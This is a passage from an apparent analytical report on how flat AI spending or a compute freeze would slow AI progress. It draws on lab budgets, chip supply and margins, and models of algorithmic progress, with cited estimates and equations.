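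Chips on order would add more compute, typically within half a year. At the current growth rate, designers will sell roughly 11 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2026, and half a year of deliveries at that pace would add 23 million. Together with the chips awaiting installation, they would raise running compute by a factor of 1.8, from about 42 million to 76 million H100 equivalents, by the second half of 2027.

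Orders may extend further ahead than that. Particle.news' *AI Spending Surges Into 2026 as Nvidia Signals Relentless Demand* reports that, around the end of 2025, Nvidia expected about half a trillion dollars of orders for its two newest generations through 2026. Nvidia will have delivered most of those chips by now, but the figure suggests that its orders extend about a year ahead. A year of deliveries at the late-2026 pace would add about 46 million H100 equivalents.

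Construction takes longer still, just under two years for the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks. If companies finished every site now under construction and filled it with chips, purchases might continue near their late-2026 pace for up to two years. That would add about 90 million H100 equivalents and bring cumulative sales to around 145 million by the end of 2028. Flat spending would bring them to about 165 million by then, so starting no new sites would at first differ little from flat spending.

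That is close to an upper limit, because no one has to buy chips for a half-finished building. Goedecke estimates that chips and the rest of the server racks make up 50% to 70% of a data center's cost, and an owner short of money could leave the halls empty.

Customers' contracts give owners some reason to finish building. CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet billed, grew from $104.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026) to $132.5 billion in the third, about ten times the revenue it expects for the year. Oracle has $664 billion under contract, more than seven times its expected revenue for fiscal 2027. Neither company can earn that money in the next few years without building much more capacity.

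But some of the customers are AI labs that depend on investors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. If they lost their funding, they might be unable to honor their contracts, and the cloud companies' lenders could then refuse to pay for the remaining construction. Backlogs are therefore much better evidence that building would continue if one cloud company ran short of credit than if investors turned against AI as a whole.

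### Limits of a fixed stock

Existing chips can maintain the current level of compute but not increase it. A lab whose compute stays constant can train another model as large as its last one, and the new model will be better if algorithms have improved. But the lab can't keep making its training runs five times larger each year. It could make one run four times larger by training for a year instead of three months, but another fourfold increase would require a four-year run.

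Labs can also get more training compute from existing chips by moving some from serving customers to training, or by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so their combined use could have grown at least fivefold even if the total had stopped growing. Their spending on compute has since grown faster than the total, which leaves less room.

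Older chips also tend to leave frontier training long before they break. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017 that have already left frontier training, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A chip that a lab buys two years after release might therefore have only two years of frontier use left. In a freeze, labs would probably use chips for longer, because they drop old designs mainly when better ones arrive.

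A large training run also needs chips that can exchange data quickly, but most of the world's chips are in separate buildings with different owners. The largest single site held only around 3% of all AI compute sold by July 2026. Yardeni Research, an investment research firm quoted by Fortune (2025), points to networks that pool idle chips from homes, offices and data centers, but notes that these can be slower than a cluster in one place.

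Large clusters would become harder to keep running without new chips. At a 9% annual failure rate, a site with a million chips loses about 250 a day. Its owner could replace them with chips from smaller sites, which would keep the largest training runs possible for longer but reduce the compute available for everything else. Serving customers and running small experiments don't require a million connected chips, so older chips spread across many sites could take over much of that work.

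## How would companies divide a fixed supply of compute?

Once a lab's compute stops growing, the lab can expand one use of it only by shrinking another. Final training runs take only a small part of the total today, so labs could keep enlarging them for a while by taking compute from experiments and from serving customers.

### How labs divide compute today

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, of which $1.8 billion went to serving customers and $5 billion to research and development (R&D). The final training runs for released models cost only about $500 million, or 10% of R&D. Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5, which trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The rest of the R&D budget paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed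 investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents the companies published before listing their shares. Final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure falls to 12% without one family of models whose cost is very uncertain. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

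Labs differ more in how much compute they use to serve customers:

| Lab and period | Serving customers | R&D and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 73% |

The 2025 figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI based its 2025 figure for Anthropic on press reports of $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The 2026 figure comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* by the economist Li Gan (2026), who took it from the registration statement Anthropic filed before its planned share sale. According to the same filing, paying customers' share was at most 38% in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

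Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If Gan's percentages apply to all of it, at least $6.5 billion went to something other than serving paying customers. That amount includes serving free users and the staff's own use of Anthropic's models, so the share for research is lower than 73%. The half that OpenAI devotes to inference includes serving its free users, which explains some of the gap between the two labs.

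All these figures come from labs whose budgets were growing fast. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Estimating how a lab would divide a budget that had stopped growing therefore requires models.

### How long final training runs could keep growing

In 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated that labs could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if total compute grew only 2.2x a year.

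An example shows when this runs out. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers, 45 for experiments and 5 for final training runs, which is roughly OpenAI's 2025 split if final runs still take a tenth of R&D compute. The lab always uses half of its compute for customers, and its final runs grow 5x a year. The last three columns show how much compute remains for experiments. The flat spending column assumes that installed compute grows from 100 units to 190, 316 and 492, as calculated earlier.

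| Year | Final training runs | Experiments: total grows 2.2x a year | Experiments: flat spending | Experiments: flat compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 25 | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| 2 | 125 | 117 | 33 | not enough compute |
| 3 | 625 | not enough compute | not enough compute | not enough compute |

If total compute grows 2.2x a year, final runs use more compute than experiments after two years, the upper end of Edelman and Ho's range, and take up all R&D compute after 2.8 years. They reach that limit after about 2.2 years if spending is flat, and after 1.4 years if compute is flat. From then on, final runs can grow no faster than total compute unless the lab also diverts chips from serving customers. Reallocation within R&D can therefore increase the compute for final runs tenfold in total, however quickly the lab does it.

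Edelman and Ho's one to two years should be ending about now, but labs seem to have used little of this reserve. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its training runs could have grown almost as fast as the old trend without taking a larger share of its compute. Instead, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to market pressure, since a larger one would have taken more time. Labs publish too little to confirm how they now divide their compute, but if a freeze began in early 2027, most of the reserve would probably still be there.

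### The best split between training and experiments

Using that reserve for training leaves less compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A lab's split is best when it would gain nothing by moving one more chip from experiments to training, or back. Economists call this condition equal marginal returns.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the condition means that the lab should use *r* times as much compute for experiments as for final training, where *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when experiment compute rises 1%. The ratio is *r* because a 1% rise in training compute raises effective compute by exactly 1%. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which would mean dividing R&D compute almost equally between the two.

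OpenAI's actual split in 2024 was nine to one, which would be best only if *r* were about 9, nearly ten times the estimate. OpenAI may have been far from the best split, but the model probably leaves out some of what the money bought. For example, Epoch AI's figures count synthetic data and unreleased models as experiments, and some of that work may benefit only later models.

The main formula in the paper assumes that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate. An appendix drops this assumption, which adds a second term:

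*growth of effective compute = (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute + (experiment share − r × training share) × (growth of training compute − growth of experiment compute)*

Growth rates here are logarithmic, and the shares are shares of R&D compute. The second term is zero if compute for training and compute for experiments grow equally fast, or if the lab already has the best split between them. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. OpenAI's 2024 figures don't meet the second condition, because they make the first bracket about 0.8 (0.90 − 0.95 × 0.10) rather than zero. If a lab with that split shifted compute from experiments to training, its effective compute would at first grow faster than the main formula predicts.

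Moving compute from experiments to final training runs would bring a modest gain. Suppose a lab's R&D compute is flat and it raises the share for final runs from 10% to 50%, which cuts experiments from 90% to 50%. Once algorithms have adjusted to the smaller experiment budget, effective compute would be 5 × (50/90)^0.95, or 2.9 times what it would have been under the old split. At the round figure of 15x annual growth used earlier, that is less than five months of progress. Raising the training share further, from 50% to 90%, would eventually lower effective compute by about 60%.

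However, a larger training run improves the next model, while the loss from canceled experiments builds up over later ones. A lab that needed a better model quickly, perhaps to persuade investors to return, would therefore have good reason to cut experiments by more than this formula implies.

### Research against customers

The other choice is between R&D as a whole and customers. Gan's model describes how the pace of research depends on it:

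*speed of capability research = productivity of the current model × (research share × installed compute)^½*

Capability research here includes both experiments and final training. Its speed is proportional to the square root of its share of compute, so halving that share slows research by a factor of about 1.4.

Gan applies this to the period between the Automated Coder milestone and AI that outperforms top human experts in virtually every field. In the baseline scenario, a lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its compute doubles every six months, its models get better at research as they improve, and the period lasts 18 months. If the lab halves its research share, the period lasts 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage. If compute were not growing,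 halving the research share would make an 18-month period √2 times as long, a delay of 7.5 months.

A freeze on compute would slow AI progress more than either figure indicates, because the 18 months in Gan's scenario depend on an eightfold increase in compute. The right-hand column below shows the results of Gan's equation when compute stays at its starting level.

| Share for capability research | Months if compute doubles every six months | Months if compute is flat |
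|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.1 | 44.8 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| 95% | 14.6 | 23.0 |

If the lab kept the same split of compute between research and customers, flat compute would delay it by almost 14 months. It could shorten the delay by about nine months by moving all the chips that serve customers to research, but this would end its revenue. Moving half of its research compute to customers to raise cash would instead lengthen the delay by another 13 months.

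Growing compute also lets a lab catch up after a pause with a smaller share of its compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a lab starting a year late could follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total compute would have quadrupled. With flat compute, it would still need half.

The exponent of one half is an assumption, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) states. Halving the research share would slow research by a factor of 1.2 if the exponent were 0.3, and by a factor of 2 if it were 1. The exponent also affects the paper's conclusions about whether extra compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers. In the baseline, the answer depends on how much of a lab's research compute customers could use once research ends. With an exponent below 0.31, taking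 the compute from capability research always sacrifices less, and with one above 0.85, taking it from customers always does.

### What a lab short of money would do

Serving customers brings in cash immediately. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes, and by Gan's percentages it spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in at least $6.70 of revenue. An additional dollar of compute might earn less than this average, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as one pool that it can move between uses, so it could quickly shift some research compute to serving paying customers.

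Serving the same customer demand also takes less compute each year. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. If demand stayed constant, a lab could meet it a year later with 57% of the compute and use the rest for research. While demand is growing, the lab could sell that capacity instead.

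However, competition discourages labs from cutting research, since a lab that does so may fall behind. In Gan's model of three competing labs, each uses half its compute for capability research, and they finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. But Gan chose the strength of competition so that labs would settle on 50%, and left revenue from customers out of their payoffs. The model therefore explains why labs resist cutting research, but doesn't show how they would respond to a shortage of cash.

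The rule of equal marginal returns applies here too. The lab should move chips from research to customers until the cash from one more chip is worth no more to it than the lost research. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and research progress each grow with the square root of the compute they use, and that the lab values them equally, so it splits its compute evenly. If a funding squeeze doubles the value of cash relative to research, the best ratio of customer to research compute becomes four to one, because the ratio changes with the square of the relative value. Research's share of compute then falls from 50% to 20%, which slows research by 37%. A moderate squeeze could therefore delay capabilities considerably even if the lab kept every chip.

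The result would be different if customers, rather than investors, withdrew. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of cloud spending while its customers can leave at any time. If they left, Anthropic would still owe money for the chips that had served them, and using those chips for research would cost little extra. Research could speed up as long as Anthropic had the cash to pay its cloud bills.

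## Would chips keep improving if AI companies bought fewer of them?

Most slowdown estimates assume that chip price-performance would keep rising about 1.4x a year even if AI companies stopped raising their budgets. But chip companies pay for research out of chip sales, so weaker AI spending could slow that improvement. It could also make chips cheaper right away, because sellers would have to accept lower profit margins.

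Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raised the first problem in a comment on Nesov's essay. He argued that chipmakers have kept up the pace of improvement only by spending exponentially more on research. If spending on chips levels off, he wrote, Nvidia's research budget will too, and gains in hardware efficiency could fall to almost nothing. Nesov replied that his 1.4x figure is a reference point from a long historical trend, which has continued even as its technical causes changed. Todd granted that sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough transistor research.

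### Where the gains come from

A commenter called romeo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that computing speed per unit of chip area has risen about 1.35x a year. Denser transistors and Nvidia's chip design contribute factors of about 1.25x and 1.1x, respectively.

Nvidia's latest generations don't fit that split well. Hopper and Blackwell chips use closely related TSMC processes, according to Epoch AI, so their transistors are very similar. Yet at the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, a Hopper chip.

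One reason is that Nvidia could double the silicon in its chips without doubling the price. A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, but silicon is a small part of the production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that silicon makes up less than 15% of the cost of the B200, a Blackwell chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, costs $2,900, and the packaging that joins the pieces costs $1,100. At the estimated gross margin of 80%, the B200 sells for about $32,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025.

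Shorter number formats also speed up computation. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's measured growth of 1.49x a year doesn't count this gain, because it multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Labs that learn to train with shorter numbers therefore gain more than the figure shows. But Blackwell already handles 4-bit numbers, so the formats can't be halved many more times.

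The newest transistors add less than romeo's 1.25x suggests. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its A14 process, due in volume in 2028, will fit almost 20% more transistors into the same area than its 2-nanometer process. The 2-nanometer process entered volume production in late 2025, so density improves only about 6% a year between the two. A14 also runs 10% to 15% faster at the same power. AI chips can still gain more than this for a while, because most of those sold in 2025 used older processes and their successors can use newer ones that TSMC has already developed.

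### How much of the research AI pays for

High-performance computing made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones made up 21% (Zheng 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*). A year earlier, high-performance computing made up 57%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. These figures overstate AI's share because high-performance computing also includes processors for PCs and game consoles, as 3DTested's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* points out.

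AI's share of advanced logic chips is much smaller when measured by production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic chip output in 2025, but over 90% of the HBM and of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology for AI chips.

| Source of improvement | Main developers | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | TSMC | about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025 |
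| Chip design and number formats | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers in the year to January 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% of supply in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90% of capacity in 2025 |

AI's share of logic chip manufacturing capacity is rising quickly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimated the share at about 15% and noted that it could double only a few more times before AI chips took up most of the capacity. Two doublings would bring it to 60%.

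Even so, TSMC could probably pay for its research without AI. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $3.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 7.8% of its $40.2 billion revenue. Smartphone chips alone brought in $8.8 billion.

If AI orders collapsed, TSMC would have to sharply cut the capital budget that pays for new factories, though it would also need fewer of them. Its sales outside high-performance computing bring in about $55 billion a year, less than its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion. Analysts expect that budget to reach $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027 (Zhang 2026, *台积电法说会*).

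Nvidia depends far more on AI, but it could raise its research budget for years even with flat revenue, if shareholders accepted lower profits. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 shows that it spent $12.9 billion on research, a tenth of its revenue, and made a net profit of $73 billion.

Memory and packaging look most exposed to a drop in AI chip purchases. Micron, a memory maker, estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. Other products could not quickly absorb that capacity. Sales of ordinary memory for phones and PCs could support some of the research it shares with HBM.

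### What happens if research budgets stop growing

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the improvement of hardware depend on research spending:

*growth rate of hardware efficiency = θ × (efficiency already reached)^−φ × (research spending)^λ*

Hardware efficiency here means price-performance, and θ sets how productive research is at the start. If φ is positive, each gain makes the next one harder. λ is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when research spending rises 1%.

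For transistors, φ does seem to be positive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that chip density had grown about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort by 2014, an increase of about 7% a year. If λ is 1, these growth rates imply a φ of about 0.19.

These values allow a rough test of Todd's objection, assuming they also hold for price-performance. Research would have to keep growing almost 7% a year to maintain gains of 1.4x a year. The table shows how much more computing a dollar would buy if research didn't grow that fast.

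| Research spending | After 3 years | After 22.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows almost 7% a year | 2.7x | 1,900x |
| Stays flat | 2.5x | 110x |
| Halves at once and stays there | 1.6x | 17x |

Flat research budgets would barely slow chip improvement over three years, because the next few gains are only slightly harder to achieve than the last. Over the two decades in Nesov's calculation, flat budgets would leave buyers with less than a tenth of the expected improvement, so Todd's objection matters much more there. A deep cut in research would slow improvement substantially even during a short freeze, though the third row probably exaggerates the effect, because a λ of 1 assumes companies can't drop their least useful projects first.

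*GATE* also includes a physical ceiling on efficiency, and the growth rate is proportional to the logarithmic distance left to that ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's level (an invented figure), improvement would slow to two thirds of its original rate after a tenfold gain and one third after a hundredfold gain. A three-year freeze would bring hardware only slightly closer to such a ceiling. Epoch AI warns that the model is more useful for qualitative patterns than for numbers.

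In the table, each change in research also takes effect immediately, although the results of chip research take years to reach buyers. TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the factories and bring production up to full volume. It plans volume production of two improved versions of A14 in 2029. If AI spending stalled in January 2027, research cuts at TSMC would therefore mostly affect the processes of the early 2030s. Nvidia designs chips on a shorter cycle, so research cuts there would affect its chips sooner.

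Factory plans can change faster. When an analyst asked about the timetable for TSMC's $265 billion investment in Arizona, the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would depend on the market.

In past downturns, too, chipmakers protected research spending more than factory spending. Global chip sales fell about 32% in 2001, 9% in 2009 and 8% in 2023. In February 2009 Intel announced that it would invest $7 billion in factories for its next process, and it began selling the chips in January 2010, about two years after the previous generation. TSMC cut its capital spending from $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023 but raised its research budget by more than a tenth. Its 2-nanometer process still arrived in 2025, as planned.

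Nvidia's revenue was flat at $27 billion in the year to January 2023, but its research spending rose 39%. SK hynix, by contrast, planned to cut its total 2023 investment by more than half. These slumps were short, and managers expected demand to return. They might protect research spending less if they thought the AI market had shrunk permanently.

### How far prices could fall

Another comment under Nesov's essay, probably by Ryan Greenblatt, predicted that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of data centers with Nvidia chips by 30% to 60%. Greenblatt made a related argument in his Redwood Research post. The comment also predicted unusually fast gains in price-performance before 2030, as research funded by the boom produces results.

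Nesov calculated the 60% limit on avoidable margins from a deliberately extreme case. An H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including networking and buildings, and Nesov assumed that 90% of the server's price was profit margin. Removing that margin would save about $31,000 per chip, a little over 60% of the total cost.

A later reply, apparently also from Nesov, puts Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of a data center's cost. By its figures, a one-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion, including $22 billion of Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia earned the B200's estimated 80% margin on all that hardware, its margin would be 35% of the site's cost. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on complete systems, so 35% is a high estimate.

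| Share of site cost removed | Compute per dollar | Equivalent time at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 10 months |
| 35% | 1.54x | 15 months |
| 60% | 2.5x | 2.7 years |

If the whole margin disappeared, a fixed budget would buy 3.7 to 4.2 times as much compute after three years with the lower margin estimates, rather than almost seven times as much with the 60% figure.

Google and Amazon already avoid most of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivered 1.9 times as much. The comparison uses what the two companies pay their manufacturers for their own chips, not what an outside customer would pay. A price war among chip sellers would therefore help Google and Amazon less than it would help labs that rely on Nvidia.

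Cheaper memory would help them more. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Shortages have since raised prices, and the report attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion of capital spending to higher component prices. If HBM prices halved, a company that pays close to production cost would save roughly 30% on components. Nvidia would save about $1,450 on each B200, less than 5% of the selling price, and might not pass the saving on to buyers.

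*GATE* represents this kind of price pressure as an adjustment cost, which makes each unit of compute more expensive when buyers expand quickly:

*cost per unit relative to the basic price = ((1 + u)^χ − 1) / (χ × u)*

Here *u* is the year's purchases as a share of installed compute, multiplied by a constant that sets how strained the supply chain is. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. If χ is 3 and the constant is 1, both chosen for illustration, a company that buys 150% of its installed compute in a year pays 3.25 times the basic price, while one that buys 40% pays 1.45 times. In this example, slower growth would more than halve the price even if the chips did not improve.

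How soon prices fell would depend on the size of the shortage. Wei said in October 2026 that demand was still far above TSMC's capacity. A small drop in orders might therefore only shorten waiting times, without lowering prices. A longer period of flat spending would put more pressure on sellers to cut prices, because TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way and their output would grow faster than buyers' budgets.

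### The supply-side estimate

The rival estimate of 1.56x a year for long-run compute growth is also romeo's. It starts with factories instead of budgets:

*training compute = computing speed per area of chip × area produced × share used in the training run × training time*

For the three years after 2025, romeo expected speed per area to grow 1.35x a year, production of AI chips 1.65x and the share used in one run 1.5x. These multiply to 3.3x, close to Nesov's 3.55x. But production was growing that fast partly because AI chips were taking up spare factory capacity, and a single run's share can't rise forever. For the longer term, romeo therefore used lower rates of 1.3x for production and 1.2x for speed per area.

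The extra area costs money, though, and Nesov argued that the cost per unit of area probably won't fall, because chips are becoming more complicated to make. In that case a fixed budget can't buy 1.3x more area each year, except while margins are shrinking. The two reconciled their estimates for 2028 to 2045 by assuming that investment would grow 1.1x a year and price-performance 1.4x, which multiply to about 1.55x. The supply-side figure therefore depends on spending rising slowly. Nesov also doubted that the rise would be smooth, and expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s before investment recovered from a lower level.

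If AI doesn't reach human level by 2045, romeo expects price-performance to improve about 1.4x a year until then. That forecast includes a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin shrinks, equivalent to about 1.07x a year over two decades. Without that gain, the forecast is 1.31x a year (1.25x from speed per area times 1.05x from cheaper manufacturing). The fourfold gain is far more than the 1.33x to 1.54x that removing Nvidia's margin would bring for a whole data center.

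### Putting the two effects together

Over three years of flat spending, the two effects roughly cancel out. If research budgets stayed flat and Nvidia gave up half its margin, a dollar would buy about three times as much compute after three years, which is growth of 1.42x to 1.45x per year. Nesov's 1.4x is therefore a fair assumption for a short freeze, although growth in any given year would depend on when new chips arrived and when prices fell.

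The assumption that compute per dollar grows 1.4x a year is less safe if AI companies stop expanding their installed compute, because chip purchases would then fall by about 90%. If research spending halved and Nvidia's whole margin disappeared, compute per dollar would grow 1.29x to 1.36x a year, reaching 2.2 to 2.5 times its starting level after three years. This slowdown would hardly affect installed compute during the freeze, because companies would be buying few chips. But once purchases resumed, each dollar would buy 10% to 20% less compute than the 1.4x trend implies.

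## How much of algorithmic progress depends on more compute?

A spending freeze slows the growth of training compute, but researchers disagree about how much it would slow algorithmic progress. If labs made their methods three times as efficient every year regardless of spending, those methods would still be 27 times as efficient after three years without extra compute. If progress requires ever more experiments, the gain could be only about fourfold.

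### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 230 language models and estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. It put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Whitfill and colleagues took the growth of METR's time horizons, subtracted the part explained by larger training runs, and treated the rest as algorithmic progress, which came to 3.5x a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, lead author of the 2024 paper, raised the estimate to about 10x a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

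| Estimate | Rate per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pretraining, the first stage of training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x to 37x | Progress on METR's tasks |
| Ho's 2026 guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training, including better data |

The first two ranges are 95% confidence intervals (the first uses updated data), and Ho's is an 80% interval. Much of the uncertainty arises because labs rarely publish their training compute. The 2024 paper also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, an objection that Ho calls potentially devastating.

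If training compute grows 5x a year, algorithmic progress accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute at the 3x rate and almost 60% at the 10x rate. The higher the rate, the more it matters whether that progress would continue during a freeze.

### The ideas-production equation

Most models of algorithmic progress use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

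*growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ (efficiency already reached)^β*

As in *GATE*'s equation for chip research, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research input. β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve.

Over time, the growth rate settles at a steady level only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That requires λ times the growth of research input to equal β times the growth of efficiency, so:

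*long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research input*

The ratio λ ÷ β is the same *r*, about 0.95, that determined the best split between training and experiments. If research input stops growing, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is zero. Researchers still find better methods, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues count staff as well as experiment compute:

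*research input = (experiment compute)^(1 − α) × (staff)^α*

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate of 0.67 for α at OpenAI, which makes staff twice as important as compute. They assume that experiment compute and staff have each grown about 3x a year. With those figures, the equation gives algorithmic progress of 2.8x a year. If compute stopped growing but the lab kept tripling its staff, progress would fall to 2x a year.

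That result depends heavily on α. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a lab divides its budget well, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If α is a third, progress would fall to 1.4x a year with flat compute and a tripling staff.

The formula also assumes that extra researchers remain useful when they have no extra chips to test their ideas on. If they don't, both figures overstate how much hiring would help. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labor can replace compute from how labs responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

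Whitfill and colleagues argue that the same investment pays for both researchers and chips, so a compute slowdown would probably come with a hiring slowdown. They calculate that even if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by 45%, compared with 50% in their compute-only model. Most of that slowdown comes directly from smaller training runs, which extra researchers can't make up for.

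### Why progress would slow gradually

Research input doesn't disappear when it stops growing. On the first day of a freeze, a lab has as many researchers and chips as the day before, and its methods improve just as fast. Progress slows later, as the same team works on harder problems. If research input stays constant, the equation gives:

*growth rate after t years = initial growth rate ÷ (1 + t ÷ T)*

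T, the time the growth rate takes to halve, is 1 ÷ (β × initial growth rate). Growth rates here are in natural logs, so 3x a year is about 1.1. Each further halving takes twice as long as the one before.

A comment under Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, probably by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a rough value for T. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies paused all compute scaling and hiring. Part of the reason was that companies would learn to use their existing staff and chips better once they stopped expanding so fast. The commenter also expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032.

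Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust faster to a new rate of compute growth, with a half-life of months, or slightly longer in a slowdown, as long as compute is still growing quickly. An adjustment that fast would require a β of around 1 or higher. The guess of two to three years implies a β of 0.3 to 0.46.

The table shows what the equation gives for a complete freeze on experiment compute and hiring, starting from progress of 3x a year:

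| β | Time for the rate to halve | Rate after 3 years | Total efficiency gain in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | 1.3x a year | 4.3x |
| 0.46 | 2 years | 1.6x a year | 7.5x |
| 0.30 | 3 years | 1.7x a year | 9.8x |
| Progress doesn't depend on inputs | Never | 3x a year | 27x |

Flat spending would slow algorithmic progress less than flat compute would, because experiment compute would still grow. If experiment compute were the only input and grew 1.4x a year, algorithmic progress would fall toward 1.4x a year instead of toward zero.

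Cutting experiment compute, by contrast, would slow progress immediately. With the values of β in the table and *r* at 0.95, halving it would slow progress by 18% to 48%. A lab that took chips from experiments to enlarge its final training run would therefore lose the benefit of the lag.

### Innovations that need larger training runs

Algorithmic progress could also depend on compute in a way the Jones equation leaves out. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so their measured benefit grows whenever labs scale up, even if nobody invents anything new.

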